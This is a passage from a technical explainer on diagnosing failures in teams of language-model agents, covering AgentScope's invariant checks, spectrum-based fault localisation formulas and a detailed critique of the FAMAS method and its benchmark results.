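A judge that reads the whole trace has to decide for itself what counts as an error. AgentScope, the system Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) present in *Diagnosing with Insights*, instead checks for ten kinds of failure, including ignored instructions, repeated steps, faulty tool calls and stopping too soon. It runs these checks on a graph it builds from the trace, in which each step is labelled with its purpose, instructions, action and result.

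Each check tests a property that should hold in a sound run. Bi and colleagues call these properties *neural invariants*. An invariant in ordinary software is a condition that a program can test exactly, such as a balance that must never fall below zero. A neural invariant needs a language model to make the judgement. For example, an agent's action should match the purpose it has just stated. A run violates this invariant if

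$$\exists\, t:\ \neg\,\text{aligned}(\text{purpose}_{t-1},\ \text{action}_t)$$

This means at some step $t$ the action doesn't fit the purpose the agent stated one step earlier. The function "aligned" sends a request to a language model, which returns true or false with a reason. If an agent says it will sort a table and then opens a different page, the check should fail.

AgentScope keeps every violation with its evidence. In a final request, a language model selects the violation that best explains the bad outcome, which may not be the earliest. In the birthplaces run, one check might flag the web surfer's incomplete list and another the verifier's unsupported approval. The model could reasonably choose the verifier's approval, even though the earliest-error rule points to the web surfer.

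Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope with reading the trace step by step and reading it all at once. The table shows each method's step-level accuracy when it was not given the task's correct answer. They built AgentErrata, a set of 303 failed runs, by inserting errors into successful ones.

| Judge | Procedure | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs | AgentErrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole trace | 5.2% | 16.7% | 2.1% |
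| GPT-4o | Step by step | 17.2% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | AgentScope | 22.4% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Whole trace | 3.5% | 21.4% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Step by step | 24.1% | 25.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | AgentScope | 22.4% | 25.4% | 31.4% |

AgentScope helped GPT-4o on both parts of Who&When. With GPT-5.1, it tied with step-by-step reading on the CaptainAgent runs and was one run behind on the others. Bi and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the labels, which usually mark the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one. They found that many of its "wrong" answers pointed to a later stage of the same chain of errors. Their explanation is plausible, but the checks may also be less useful to a stronger judge.

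AgentScope's large lead on AgentErrata is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bi and colleagues inserted errors from the same ten categories that their system checks for. They report that AgentScope, when not given the correct answer, identified the type of failure in about 44% to 46% of these runs, compared with about 18% to 21% for a judge given the list of categories in its prompt. Their measure counts a run as correct if any of the predicted types matches the label, which helps a method that proposes several.

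Running all the checks with GPT-4o took 7 requests and about 25 seconds for a 4-step trace, and 242 requests and about 12 minutes for a 120-step trace. The search for repeated steps was the slowest check because it compares many pairs of segments. The checks are independent, so a developer could run them in parallel, or run only those for the failures that a particular team of agents tends to have.

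## Ranking suspects by comparing repeated runs

If a team sometimes succeeds at a task, a developer can look for what its failed runs share and its successful runs lack. A judge model that reads only one failed trace can't make this comparison. *AgentFixer* (2026) presents a tool that gives a language model one failed and one successful trace of the same task and asks it to list the main differences and diagnose the failure. In both of the paper's example cases, a similar tool that used only the failed trace produced very general descriptions and missed the underlying problem.

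Two runs of a team usually differ in many ways, and most of the differences are harmless. *Spectrum-based fault localisation* uses many runs instead of two, and ranks the parts of a system by how much more often they are active in failed runs than in successful ones. Software engineers developed it for ordinary programs, and a method called FAMAS applies it to teams of language-model agents.

### Finding a faulty line in an ordinary program

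Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, use a small program that should return the middle one of three numbers. In Python it would look like this:

```python
def mid(x, y, z):
    m = z
    if y < z:
        if x < y:
            m = y
        elif x < z:
            m = y      # fault: this should be m = x
    else:
        if x > y:
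            m = y
        elif x > z:
            m = x
    return m
```

The program gives the right answer on five of six test inputs, but for 2, 1, 3 it gives 1 instead of 2. A testing tool records which lines each test runs, producing a *coverage matrix*. In the extract below, 1 means the test ran the line and 0 means it did not.

| Line | 3,3,5 | 5,3,4 | 1,2,3 | 5,5,5 | 3,2,1 | 2,1,3 (failed) | Tarantula score |
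|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `m = z` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| `if x < y` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| `m = y` (first, correct) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `elif x < z` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| `m = y` (second, faulty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| `if x > y` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest way to use this matrix is to take the lines that the failed test ran and remove every line that a successful test also ran. Here that leaves no suspects, because the input 3, 3, 5 also runs the faulty line but gives the right answer, since $x$ and $y$ happen to be equal. Jones and Harrold's formula, Tarantula, allows for successful tests that run the faulty line by giving each line a *suspiciousness score* instead of removing it.

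The score depends on four counts for each line. In the notation of Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao, in *A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis*, they are:

- $a_{ef}$, the number of failed tests that ran the line
- $a_{nf}$, the number of failed tests that did not
- $a_{ep}$, the number of successful tests that ran it
- $a_{np}$, the number of successful tests that did not

Tarantula compares the share of failed tests that ran the line with the share of successful tests that did:

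$$\text{Tarantula}=\frac{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}$$

The only failed test ran the faulty line, and so did one of the five successful tests. The line's score is therefore $1/(1+0.2)=0.83$, the highest in the program, so a developer following the ranking would read it first. A line that every test runs scores 0.5.

Researchers have since tried dozens of other formulas, many of them borrowed from fields that also need to measure how similar two patterns are. Ochiai came from biology and Kulczynski2 from work on clustering data:

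$$\text{Ochiai}=\frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}$$

$$\text{Kulczynski2}=\frac12\left(\frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{ep}}\right)$$

Both formulas combine the same two fractions: the share of failed runs in which the part was active, and the share of runs using the part that failed. Kulczynski2 is their ordinary average, and Ochiai is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Under either formula, a part scores 1 only if it was active in every failed run and in no successful run.

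Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund's *An Evaluation of Similarity Coefficients for Software Fault Localization* compared Ochiai with Tarantula and two other formulas on faulty versions of seven small C programs. Ochiai did best, reducing the code a developer would have to inspect by 5% on average compared with the next best formula, and by up to 30% in some cases.

### Six runs of an agent team

The same counts work for a team of agents if each run is treated as a test. This example adapts a Magentic-One failure that *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses to explain FAMAS. For a GAIA question, the team must find the volume of a fish bag calculated in a University of Leicester paper on how to feed a dragon. The team searches for the paper using a poor description, gets the wrong results and never recovers.

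Suppose the team attempts the question six times, failing four times and succeeding twice:

| What happened | Failed runs (of 4) | Successful runs (of 2) | Tarantula | Ochiai | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator made a plan | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| A vague web search returned the wrong results | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The file surfer could not find a file | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
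| A search for the paper's full title found it | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the plan, Ochiai gives $4/\sqrt{4\times 6}=0.82$ and Kulczynski2 gives $\tfrac12(4/4+4/6)=0.83$. For the file error, they give $1/\sqrt{4\times 1}=0.50$ and $\tfrac12(1/4+1/1)=0.63$. Both formulas rank the vague search first.

A file error like this one can mislead a judge model. The words "Error" and "file not found" stand out in the real trace, and Ge and colleagues report that a judge model attributed the failure to that step. Ochiai and Kulczynski2 give the error a lower score than the vague search because three of the four failures happened without it. Tarantula gives both the same score because the error never appeared in a successful run, so the developer would have two suspects tied for first place.

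Only the order of the scores matters. A score of 0.82 for the plan does not mean that the plan is 82% likely to be at fault, because every part that is active in all the runs gets the same score, which depends only on how many runs failed. If five of the six runs had failed, the same plan would have scored 0.91 under Ochiai.

The method is weak at finding faults in steps that occur in every run. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, a survey by de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016), notes that a faulty statement in a program's main class can get too low a suspicion score because both successful and failed tests run it. A correct statement that handles errors can score too high because it runs only after something has gone wrong. An agent's apology for a missing file could likewise score too high and mislead a developer.

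The choice of what to count as a "part" is at least as important as the formula, even in short programs. In *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, Kapugama (2026) starts from one failing input and cuts it into smaller inputs, some of which still fail and some of which succeed. For example, one program should count the letters "a" and "e" in a word but misses every "e". From "accurate", the method produces failing inputs such as "rate" and "te", and successful ones such as "accu" and "ra". The faulty line checks every letter, so it runs on failing and successful inputs alike. Across 136 programs of 11 to 115 lines, ranking the statements alone did about as well as chance. The results improved when Kapugama also scored whether each condition came out true or false, which can differ between tests that run the same lines.

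### Choosing the parts of a team to rank

A program is already divided into lines, but an agent team has no obvious equivalent. Almost anything that appears in some runs but not others can be ranked instead. For example, *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) divides the space around a robot arm into small cubes and ranks them by how often the arm passes through them in failed attempts.

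Agents are the most natural suspects to rank. In 2015, before teams of language models existed, Passos, Abreu and Rossetti ranked agents by suspiciousness in *Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation for Multi-Agent Systems*. FAMAS is the first such method for language-model teams, but not for multi-agent systems in general.

Ranking agents works badly when they all take part in every run, because they then have identical counts. In *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen (2026) had this problem with HyperAgent, the software-engineering team mentioned earlier. Nguyen ran HyperAgent 20 times on each of five programming tasks and tried to break the ties by counting the messages each role sent.

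On one task, which the team failed in 11 of 20 runs, the most suspicious role scored 0.741 under Ochiai and the planner scored 0.722. These scores contain little information, because any role that was active in all 20 runs would score $11/\sqrt{11\times 20}=0.74$, however many messages it sent. Nguyen converts each message count into a number between 0 and 1 with a formula that rises very steeply. With the default setting, one message gives 0.99995, so further messages add almost nothing.

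Nguyen got better results by counting only the messages that resembled the team's final code. The top-ranked role then matched the label on three of the five tasks. A judge model had assigned the labels by reading the failed traces, so this is agreement between two automatic methods on a very small sample. Even if the ranking were correct, the developer would learn only which role caused the failure, not which of its actions to change.

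### How FAMAS turns traces into a ranking

FAMAS ranks *agent-action-state triples* rather than whole agents. Each triple records which agent acted, what it did and what state resulted. The vague search might become "web surfer, searches for the paper, gets unrelated results". A search by the same agent that finds the paper would be a different triple, so FAMAS can separate failed searches from successful ones even when every run contains a search.

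Starting from one failed run, FAMAS works in five stages:

1. **Run the task again.** The team attempts the same task 20 more times from the beginning. Because agents act partly at random, some of these runs may succeed.
2. **Extract the triples.** A program splits each of the 21 traces into chunks that a language model can handle. The model turns each chunk into a list of triples.
3. **Merge equivalent triples.** The wording varies between runs, so "looks up the paper" and "searches for the article" would otherwise count as different actions. The program groups the triples by agent, and the model then groups those with the same meaning within each agent. One representative replaces each group.
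4. **Build the matrices.** One matrix records whether each triple appears in each run, and another records how many times. A separate list records which runs succeeded. FAMAS builds the same two matrices for whole agents.
5. **Score and rank.** FAMAS scores each triple in the original failed run and returns the one with the highest score.

The counts depend on the merging stage. If the model left the vague search under four different names, each would appear in only one failure and score no higher than the file error. If it merged the vague searches with the successful ones, the combined triple would appear in all six runs and score the same as the plan.

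### The FAMAS formula

Ge and colleagues start from Kulczynski2 and add four factors for features of agent teams that ordinary programs lack. Agents often repeat an action when they get stuck, and some agents are far more active than others. The score of a triple is

$$S=\alpha\cdot K_\lambda\cdot(1+\beta)\cdot(1+\gamma)$$

$K_\lambda$ is Kulczynski2 with a change to the way it counts runs. In the plain formula, a run adds 1 to the count if it contains the triple, however often. In FAMAS, a run that contains the triple $f$ times adds $\lambda^{f-1}$, where $\lambda$ is normally 0.9:

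$$\tilde a_{ef}=\sum_{\text{failed runs with the triple}}\lambda^{f-1},\qquad \tilde a_{ep}=\sum_{\text{successful runs with the triple}}\lambda^{f-1}$$

$$K_\lambda=\frac12\left(\frac{\tilde a_{ef}}{\tilde a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\frac{\tilde a_{ef}}{\tilde a_{ef}+\tilde a_{ep}}\right)$$

A triple that appears once in a run still adds 1, but one that appears five times adds only 0.66. The four factors have these purposes:

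| Factor | How FAMAS calculates it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$, decay | Each further appearance in a run multiplies that run's contribution by 0.9 | Reduces the weight of actions that agents repeat as a matter of routine, such as planning |
| $\alpha$, boost | $1+\log_{1/\lambda}(f_0)$, where $f_0$ is the number of appearances in the original failed run | Raises the score of an action that the team kept repeating in the run under investigation |
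| $\beta$, share of activity | The triple's appearances in all runs, divided by all the actions its agent took | Stops very active agents from dominating the ranking |
| $\gamma$, coverage | The number of runs that contain the triple, divided by the number in which its agent was active | Distinguishes what an agent does regularly from what it does only in particular situations |

The vague search in the six-run example shows how they combine. One of the failures is the original run, and the other five runs are reruns. Suppose the team made the search twice in the original run, as it did in the real case, and once in each of the other three failures. Suppose also that the web surfer was active in all six runs and took 25 actions in total.

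The original run adds 0.9 to the count of failures and the others add 1 each, so $\tilde a_{ef}=3.9$. No failed run lacks the search and no successful run contains it, so the other counts are zero:

$$K_\lambda=\frac12\left(\frac{3.9}{3.9}+\frac{3.9}{3.9}\right)=1$$

The remaining factors are

$$\alpha=1+\log_{1/0.9}(2)=7.58,\qquad \beta=\frac{5}{25}=0.20,\qquad \gamma=\frac46=0.67$$

and the score is

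$$S=7.58\times 1\times 1.20\times 1.67\approx 15.2$$

The plan scores much less. If the orchestrator made one plan in each run and took 60 actions in total, the plan's score is $1\times 0.83\times 1.10\times 2=1.83$. The file error scores $1\times 0.63\times 2\times 2=2.50$ if it was the file surfer's only action in the six runs. It now ranks above the plan, whereas plain Kulczynski2 ranks it below. The order changes because the score is normalised for activity, which gives an action the highest possible values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ when it is the agent's only one.

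FAMAS ranks the vague search first in this example mainly because the team repeated it. If the team had made the search only once in the original run, $\alpha$ would be 1, the search would score 1.94, and the file error would rank first, even though plain Kulczynski2 ranks the two correctly. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, two appearances in the original run multiply a score by 7.58, and five multiply it by about 16. The activity and coverage factors together can multiply it by at most 4. The boost from repetition is also far stronger than the decay, so a sound action that a stuck team keeps repeating may rank above the mistake that got the team stuck.

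### Results on Who&When

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on all 184 failed runs in Who&When. It named the right agent in 106 (57.6%) and the right step in 54 (29.3%). They also replaced the FAMAS formula with plain ones, keeping the same reruns and triples. The figures for GPT-4o as a judge come from Zhang and colleagues' tests in which the judge didn't have the correct answer to the task. The results table in the FAMAS paper misstates one of these figures, giving 53.4% instead of 32.8% for how often the step-by-step judge found the right agent in the Magentic-One runs.

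| Method | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, Magentic-One runs | Agent, CaptainAgent runs | Step, CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole trace | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| Tarantula | 8.6% | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Kulczynski2 | 62.1% | 24.1% | 50.8% | 19.8% |
| Ochiai | 62.1% | 25.9% | 50.8% | 19.8% |
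| FAMAS | 62.1% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 23.8% |

FAMAS found the correct step in 24 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, while GPT-4o found it in five at best. Plain Ochiai, which also compares runs, found it in 15, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o comes from comparing runs. FAMAS's own formula adds another nine correct steps.

FAMAS found the step that caused the failure in 30 of the 126 CaptainAgent runs, only six more than random guessing would. The plain formulas did no better than chance. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to run length, since the short CaptainAgent runs give the method less behaviour to compare.

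Tarantula fails partly because an answer counts as correct only if the right triple ranks first with no ties. Tarantula gives a score of 1 to every triple that never appears in a successful run, so if a failed run contains several such triples, they tie for first. If none of the reruns succeeds, all the triples tie. The other formulas also use the number of failures that contain each triple, which breaks many of these ties.

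The comparison with GPT-4o favours FAMAS in two ways. First, FAMAS has to know which reruns succeeded, which on these tasks normally requires the correct answer, so a fairer comparison would give GPT-4o the answer too. Second, the original prompt for reading the whole trace left the steps unnumbered. In a test by Ma and colleagues that fixed both problems, GPT-4o found the step that caused the failure far more often than FAMAS did on the CaptainAgent runs, but only half as often on the Magentic-One runs.

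Newer judges are stronger. Even without being given the correct answer, Claude Opus 4.6 found the faulty step about twice as often as FAMAS on the CaptainAgent runs, but only two-thirds as often on the Magentic-One runs. On this evidence, repeated runs are worth considering for long traces, and a good judge model is the better choice for short ones. FAMAS also takes far longer, averaging 105 minutes per failure.

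However, a judge picks one step, while FAMAS picks a triple that may appear at several steps. In the dragon example, the triple for the vague search appears at both step 3 and step 21, so FAMAS would be counted correct if the annotators had chosen either. This helps FAMAS most on long runs, where agents repeat themselves more. Its boost for repetition also makes these triples more likely to rank first.

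Qi and colleagues provide a rough check on how much this leniency matters. They also scored judges by accepting either the labelled step or any of the three steps before it. Under this rule, four models (GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored between 20.7% and 29.3% on the Magentic-One runs. FAMAS's 41.4% is still clearly higher, although a repeated triple can cover steps that are much more than three steps apart.

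The reruns also differ from the original runs because Ge and colleagues rebuilt the teams from the information in Who&When and replayed the tasks with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model they also used to extract the triples. Most of the original failures came from teams that used GPT-4o. A weaker or different model may make different mistakes, which would make the pattern the method looks for less clear. FAMAS might do better on a developer's own team, where the reruns can use the same system. *Spectrum-Based Failure Attribution for Multi-agent Systems*, a later version of the work, describes the same approach.

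### Which factors in the formula help

Ge and colleagues removed parts of the formula and repeated the test on the same runs:

| Version | Correct agents (of 184) | Correct steps (of 184) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Kulczynski2 | 100 | 39 |
| FAMAS without the decay and the boost | 104 | 43 |
| FAMAS without the share of activity ($\beta$) | 106 | 51 |
| FAMAS without the coverage factor ($\gamma$) | 103 | 51 |
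| Full FAMAS | 106 | 54 |

The four factors together raise the number of correctly identified steps from 39 to 54, but barely change the number of correctly identified agents. Most of the gain comes from the two factors that deal with repetition, since FAMAS finds 11 fewer steps without them. Removing either $\beta$ or $\gamma$ lowers the count by only three, which could easily be chance.

No version removes the boost and keeps the decay, so the test can't show which of the two is responsible. FAMAS found 47 correct steps with $\lambda$ at 0.65 and 54 with $\lambda$ between 0.90 and 0.95. Raising $\lambda$ makes the decay gentler, but it also makes the boost stronger, because $\lambda$ sets the base of the logarithm. A second appearance in the original run multiplies the score by 2.6 when $\lambda$ is 0.65 and by 7.58 when it is 0.90. The improvement may therefore come from favouring repeated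 actions more heavily. At $\lambda=1$, where there is no decay and the logarithm is undefined, FAMAS found only 46 correct steps.

Ge and colleagues tried these settings on the same 184 runs as the headline result. If they chose 0.9 because it did best there, 54 is probably a little higher than the method would achieve on new failures. The gain over the plain formula's 39 is probably real, since every value of $\lambda$ they report scored higher than that.

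The number of reruns had a smaller effect than the formula. Ge and colleagues drew five random subsets of the reruns for each size. FAMAS found an average of 46.0 steps with five reruns, 47.6 with 10 and 50.8 with 15, compared with 54 with all 20. Five reruns with the full formula found more steps than 20 reruns with plain Ochiai, which found 40. A developer who cannot do 20 reruns can start with five and add more if the top suspects have similar scores.

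## Where spectrum-based fault localisation breaks down in agent teams

A suspiciousness score depends on differences between failed and successful runs. It can mislead when the faulty part is the same in both, when there are too few successes, or when the failed run lacks something it needed. Researchers have measured some of these problems. Others are known only from the formulas, which show that they can happen but not how often.

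### Parts that are active in every run

Suppose the verifier in the birthplaces team approves every list it receives, because its instructions don't mention missing entries. The team succeeds when the web surfer returns a complete list and fails when it doesn't. If 10 of 20 runs fail, the approval has an Ochiai score of $10/\sqrt{10\times 20}=0.71$, the same as every other action that occurs in all 20 runs. The incomplete list scores 1, which is useful, but the ranking doesn't show that better instructions for the verifier would also have prevented the failures.

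FAMAS can separate actions that occur in every run, but it does so with an activity factor, which raises an action's score according to its share of the agent's actions. If approving the list is the verifier's only action, the factor doubles its score. If making the plan is one of the orchestrator's ten actions, the factor raises its score by only 10%. The approval would therefore rank above the plan regardless of which was at fault. Ge and colleagues did not test this consequence of the formula.

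Passos and colleagues described the basic problem in 2015 for agents without language models. Such agents are always active, so a record of which ones took part contains almost no information. They instead recorded whether each agent behaved as expected at each time step, and whether the team as a whole performed as expected. They tested this on 25 simulated gold miners with inserted faults. The ten best of 42 formulas averaged 96.26% on a measure of how few agents a developer has to inspect before finding the faulty one.

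They first ran a correct version of the same team to determine what behaviour was expected. A developer debugging an agent team has no correct version, so they would need another way to identify unexpected behaviour, perhaps a judge model.

### Tasks that the team never completes

If every run fails, Tarantula has to divide zero by zero, so its score is undefined. The other two formulas still give a number. With $F$ failed runs, they reduce to

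$$\text{Ochiai}=\sqrt{\frac{a_{ef}}{F}},\qquad \text{Kulczynski2}=\frac12\left(\frac{a_{ef}}{F}+1\right)$$

These scores measure only how often an action recurs. If all 21 runs of the dragon question failed, a plan made in every run would score 1 under both formulas. A vague search made in 14 of them would score 0.82 and 0.83, so the routine plan would rank above the mistaken search.

FAMAS identified the right step in only 4 of the 184 runs in Who&When (2.2%) when it used the Tarantula formula. Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to the formula's reliance on successful runs. They don't report how many tasks had no successful rerun, but hard tasks are likely to have none fairly often. A team that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all 20 reruns with probability $0.95^{20}=0.36$. At a 2% success rate, the probability is 0.67. Nguyen avoided the problem by choosing tasks on which HyperAgent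 succeeded and failed about equally often.

Having too few failed runs is also a problem. If all 20 reruns succeed, every action that occurs only in the original failed run scores 1 under all three formulas, even if it was harmless.

### Messages that nobody sent

FAMAS scores only the triples in the original failed run. In the dragon example, both successful runs searched for the paper's full title and none of the failed runs did. This difference is probably the best clue to a repair, but the search scores zero and can't appear in the failed run's ranking.

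A developer could add "did not search for the full title" as a separate part. It would be present in all four failures and neither success, so it would score 1. This works only if at least one run contains the missing action. If the orchestrator never asks the verifier to look for missing presidents, a developer could not tell from the runs that such a request was possible. Both the remedy and its limit are inferences from what the method counts, and the published FAMAS experiments did not test either.

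### Faults that depend on each other

Suppose actions A and B each occur in half of 20 runs, independently of each other. Five runs contain both, five contain only A, five contain only B and five contain neither. The table compares two ways in which these actions could cause failures:

| How A and B cause failure | Failed runs | Ochiai score of each | Repair for a run that contains both |
|---|---|---|---|
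| Only when they occur together | 5 | 0.71 | Correct either one |
| Either is enough | 15 | 0.82 | Correct both |

When A and B cause failures only together, each gets a lower score because half of the runs that contain it succeed. An error message that appears in four of the five failures and no successes would score $4/\sqrt{5\times 4}=0.89$ and rank above both, even if it were only a symptom.

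In both cases A and B tie, so the developer can't tell from their scores whether to correct one or both. The developer can find out from the coverage matrix, because if the runs with only A succeeded, A is harmless by itself.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, argue that any single ranking has this weakness. Of the 90 failures they simulated, 30 had one faulty message, 30 had two messages that both needed repair, and 30 had two messages where repairing either was enough. Repairing the two messages with the highest Shapley values always rescued the run, but it was the full and correct answer only in the third of cases where both repairs were necessary. They did not test a spectrum formula, but FAMAS also produces a single ranked list.

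Scoring pairs of actions would reveal combinations that scoring actions one at a time would miss. But a run with 30 different triples has 435 pairs, and with only 20 reruns, some pairs would probably match the failures by chance.

### Repeated plans that outrank the mistake

FAMAS multiplies an action's score by a factor that grows quickly as the action repeats in the original failed run. With the decay set to 0.9, the factor is about 7.6 for two appearances and about 11.4 for three. Magentic-One makes a new plan when it gets stuck, so its failed runs are the most likely to contain repeated plans.

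In the six-run dragon example, the vague search scored 15.2 after appearing twice in the original run. Now suppose the orchestrator planned three times in that run and once in each of the others, for a total of 8 plans among its 60 actions. The plan's score is

$$11.4\times 0.83\times 1.13\times 2\approx 21.4$$

The plan therefore ranks above the search, even though the team also planned in every successful run. Under plain Kulczynski2, the search still ranks first.

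These multipliers come from the published equations. The code behind the results may treat repetition differently, for example by capping the boost, so a developer should check it before relying on it. Removing the boost may not be wise, since FAMAS found 11 fewer correct steps on Who&When without the boost and the decay. As a precaution, a developer can calculate the ranking with and without the boost and be suspicious of any action that comes first only because of it.

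### Triples that the model gets wrong

A small error in how the language model groups the triples can change the ranking. If it splits the vague search into two triples, each appearing in two of the four failures, the Ochiai score for the search falls from 1 to $2/\sqrt{4\times 2}=0.71$ for each triple, and the plan ranks first with 0.82.

The description of the resulting state matters just as much. If the model writes "gets search results" for both a bad search and a good one, the two become the same triple. To tell them apart, the model has to notice that the bad search returned the wrong results, which is part of what makes diagnosis difficult for a judge model. Ge and colleagues tested the parts of their formula but not the accuracy of the triples, so it isn't clear how many of the method's mistakes come from inaccurate triples.

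Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) also object in *TrajAudit*, a study of failed coding agents, that the triples record actions but leave out the agent's reasoning, which they consider a key sign of failure in these agents. An agent that misreads a request may open the same file as one that understood it, and the two actions would look identical in the coverage matrix.

### What a ranking costs

The average of 105 minutes per failure hides a large difference between the two types of team:

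| Stage | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Running the task 20 more times | 21 minutes | 136 minutes |
| Extracting the triples | 6 minutes | 103 minutes |
| Merging equivalent triples | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Total | 38 minutes | 248 minutes |

Calculating the scores takes less than a minute, while the experts who labelled Who&When needed about 27 minutes per run. The experts' time is also more expensive, and a developer could shorten the wait by doing the reruns in parallel.

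Wang and colleagues put a single run of a coding agent at nearly one US dollar, so 20 reruns would cost close to $20 per failure. Each rerun also repeats any real-world effects of the task, such as sending email.

Doing five reruns instead of 20 would save most of this cost, and on Who&When the method still found the correct step in an average of only eight fewer of the 184 runs. The result also depends on which reruns the method uses, ranging from 44 to 49 correct steps across five different samples of five reruns.

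More runs did not reliably help Nguyen either. When Ochiai ranked roles by their message counts, its top suspect matched the judge model's on two of five tasks with 10 or 15 runs, but on only one with all 20. That one-task difference could easily be chance, though Nguyen suggests the judge model's labels may have become less consistent as it read more failures.

### Short and long traces

Ge and colleagues divided the Magentic-One runs into five groups by length. Accuracy was lowest for runs of up to 11 steps, highest for those of 12 to 37 steps, and lower for longer ones. Long runs contain more actions that could coincide with failures by chance. The groups average only about 12 runs each, so the exact boundaries are unreliable.

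Their longest run has 65 steps, exactly half the 130 in the longest Who&When trace. They may have merged some log entries, such as the several that Who&When uses when the orchestrator chooses an agent. If they also merged entries when scoring, FAMAS had fewer steps to choose from than the judge models did, and its 41.4% on Magentic-One runs would be somewhat inflated.

On the short CaptainAgent runs, FAMAS's step-level accuracy was 23.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 32%, which includes the 19.1% expected from random choice. GPT-4o, given the correct answer to the task and reading each run step by step, did slightly better (25.5%) without any reruns.

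### A verdict on every run

FAMAS needs each of its 20 reruns to be judged a success or a failure. A judge model doesn't, so comparisons between the two methods are uneven. Judging the reruns can also be expensive. On a GAIA question, a program can compare each answer with the correct one, but if the task is to write a market report, a person or another model has to assess 20 reports before the ranking can begin.

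A wrong verdict can also change the ranking. In the six-run dragon example, suppose the checker mistakenly marks one of the two successes as a failure. The vague search now appears in four of five apparent failures and scores 0.89 under Ochiai. The plan appears in all five and in the remaining success, so it scores $5/\sqrt{5\times 6}=0.91$ and ranks first. With 20 reruns, a single wrong verdict usually matters less, but a checker that repeats the same mistake could still badly distort the ranking.

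### An independent test on coding agents

Wang and colleagues tested a version of FAMAS on RootSE, their set of 102 failed attempts to repair or extend real software. The traces are long, averaging 52 steps, but they all come from single agents, so the test doesn't cover failures of communication between agents.

Two annotators independently labelled the earliest decisive error and agreed well (kappa 0.78). For 30 of the failures, they also corrected the labelled step and resumed the agent, and it succeeded every time. These labels are therefore much better supported than Who&When's, though this evidence doesn't prove that an earlier correction would have failed.

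The researchers changed FAMAS considerably. They used at least three runs per failure, including successful ones where available, and gave the ranking to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the final choice. The other methods in the table use the same model. In TRAIL, the model first looks for all errors of 20 listed types, then chooses the decisive one. The "reference" is a correct repair of the software.

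| Method | Exact step, no reference | Exact step, with reference | Within three steps, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 24.5% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| Step by step | 22.6% | 23.5% | 44.1% |
| Binary search | 11.8% | 18.6% | 39.2% |
| TRAIL | 30.4% | 38.2% | 50.0% |
| FAMAS with a judge | 30.4% | 25.5% | 52.0% |
| TrajAudit | 52.0% | 49.0% | 65.7% |

Without a reference, FAMAS with a judge found six more correct steps out of 102 than a judge reading the whole trace, but three of the whole-trace failures occurred because the trace was too long for the model. With a reference, FAMAS found two fewer. The two methods did equally well when answers within three steps of the correct one were counted. FAMAS explained the failure correctly less often, in 28.4% of cases compared with 42.4% for whole-trace reading. On this evidence, a ranking from a few runs helps a good judge little, although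 20 reruns might do better.

In this test, the reported token count per failure is 47,000 for FAMAS and 138,000 for TrajAudit. The FAMAS count almost certainly leaves out the reruns and much of the work of extracting triples, because it is smaller than a single average trace. Traces in RootSE average about 288,000 characters, or roughly 72,000 tokens.

TrajAudit uses only the failed trace. A model first reads the failed software test and suggests which phase of the work probably went wrong. A program then hides most of the tool output, keeping code changes and results that contain words such as "error" or "exception". An agent reads the shortened trace and opens hidden output when it needs more evidence. Accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.3% without the initial suggestion, and to 38.2% when no output was hidden.

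Early mistakes remain difficult for TrajAudit to locate. When the error came in the first fifth of the trace, its accuracy was only 19% to 26%, depending on the model. Most of its wrong answers pointed to a step after the actual error, because a flawed plan often becomes visible only when the agent starts changing code. Comparing runs could in principle help if successful runs began with a different plan.

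### Comparing one success with one failure

A developer who has one successful run can skip the scores and ask a model to compare its trace with the failed one, as *AgentFixer* does. *AgentFixer* ran IBM's CUGA, a team of eight agents, on 24 tasks with three language models. On 13 of the tasks, at least one model succeeded and at least one failed, which gave 26 pairs of successful and failed traces. GPT-4o diagnosed each failure twice, once from the failed trace alone and once from both traces.

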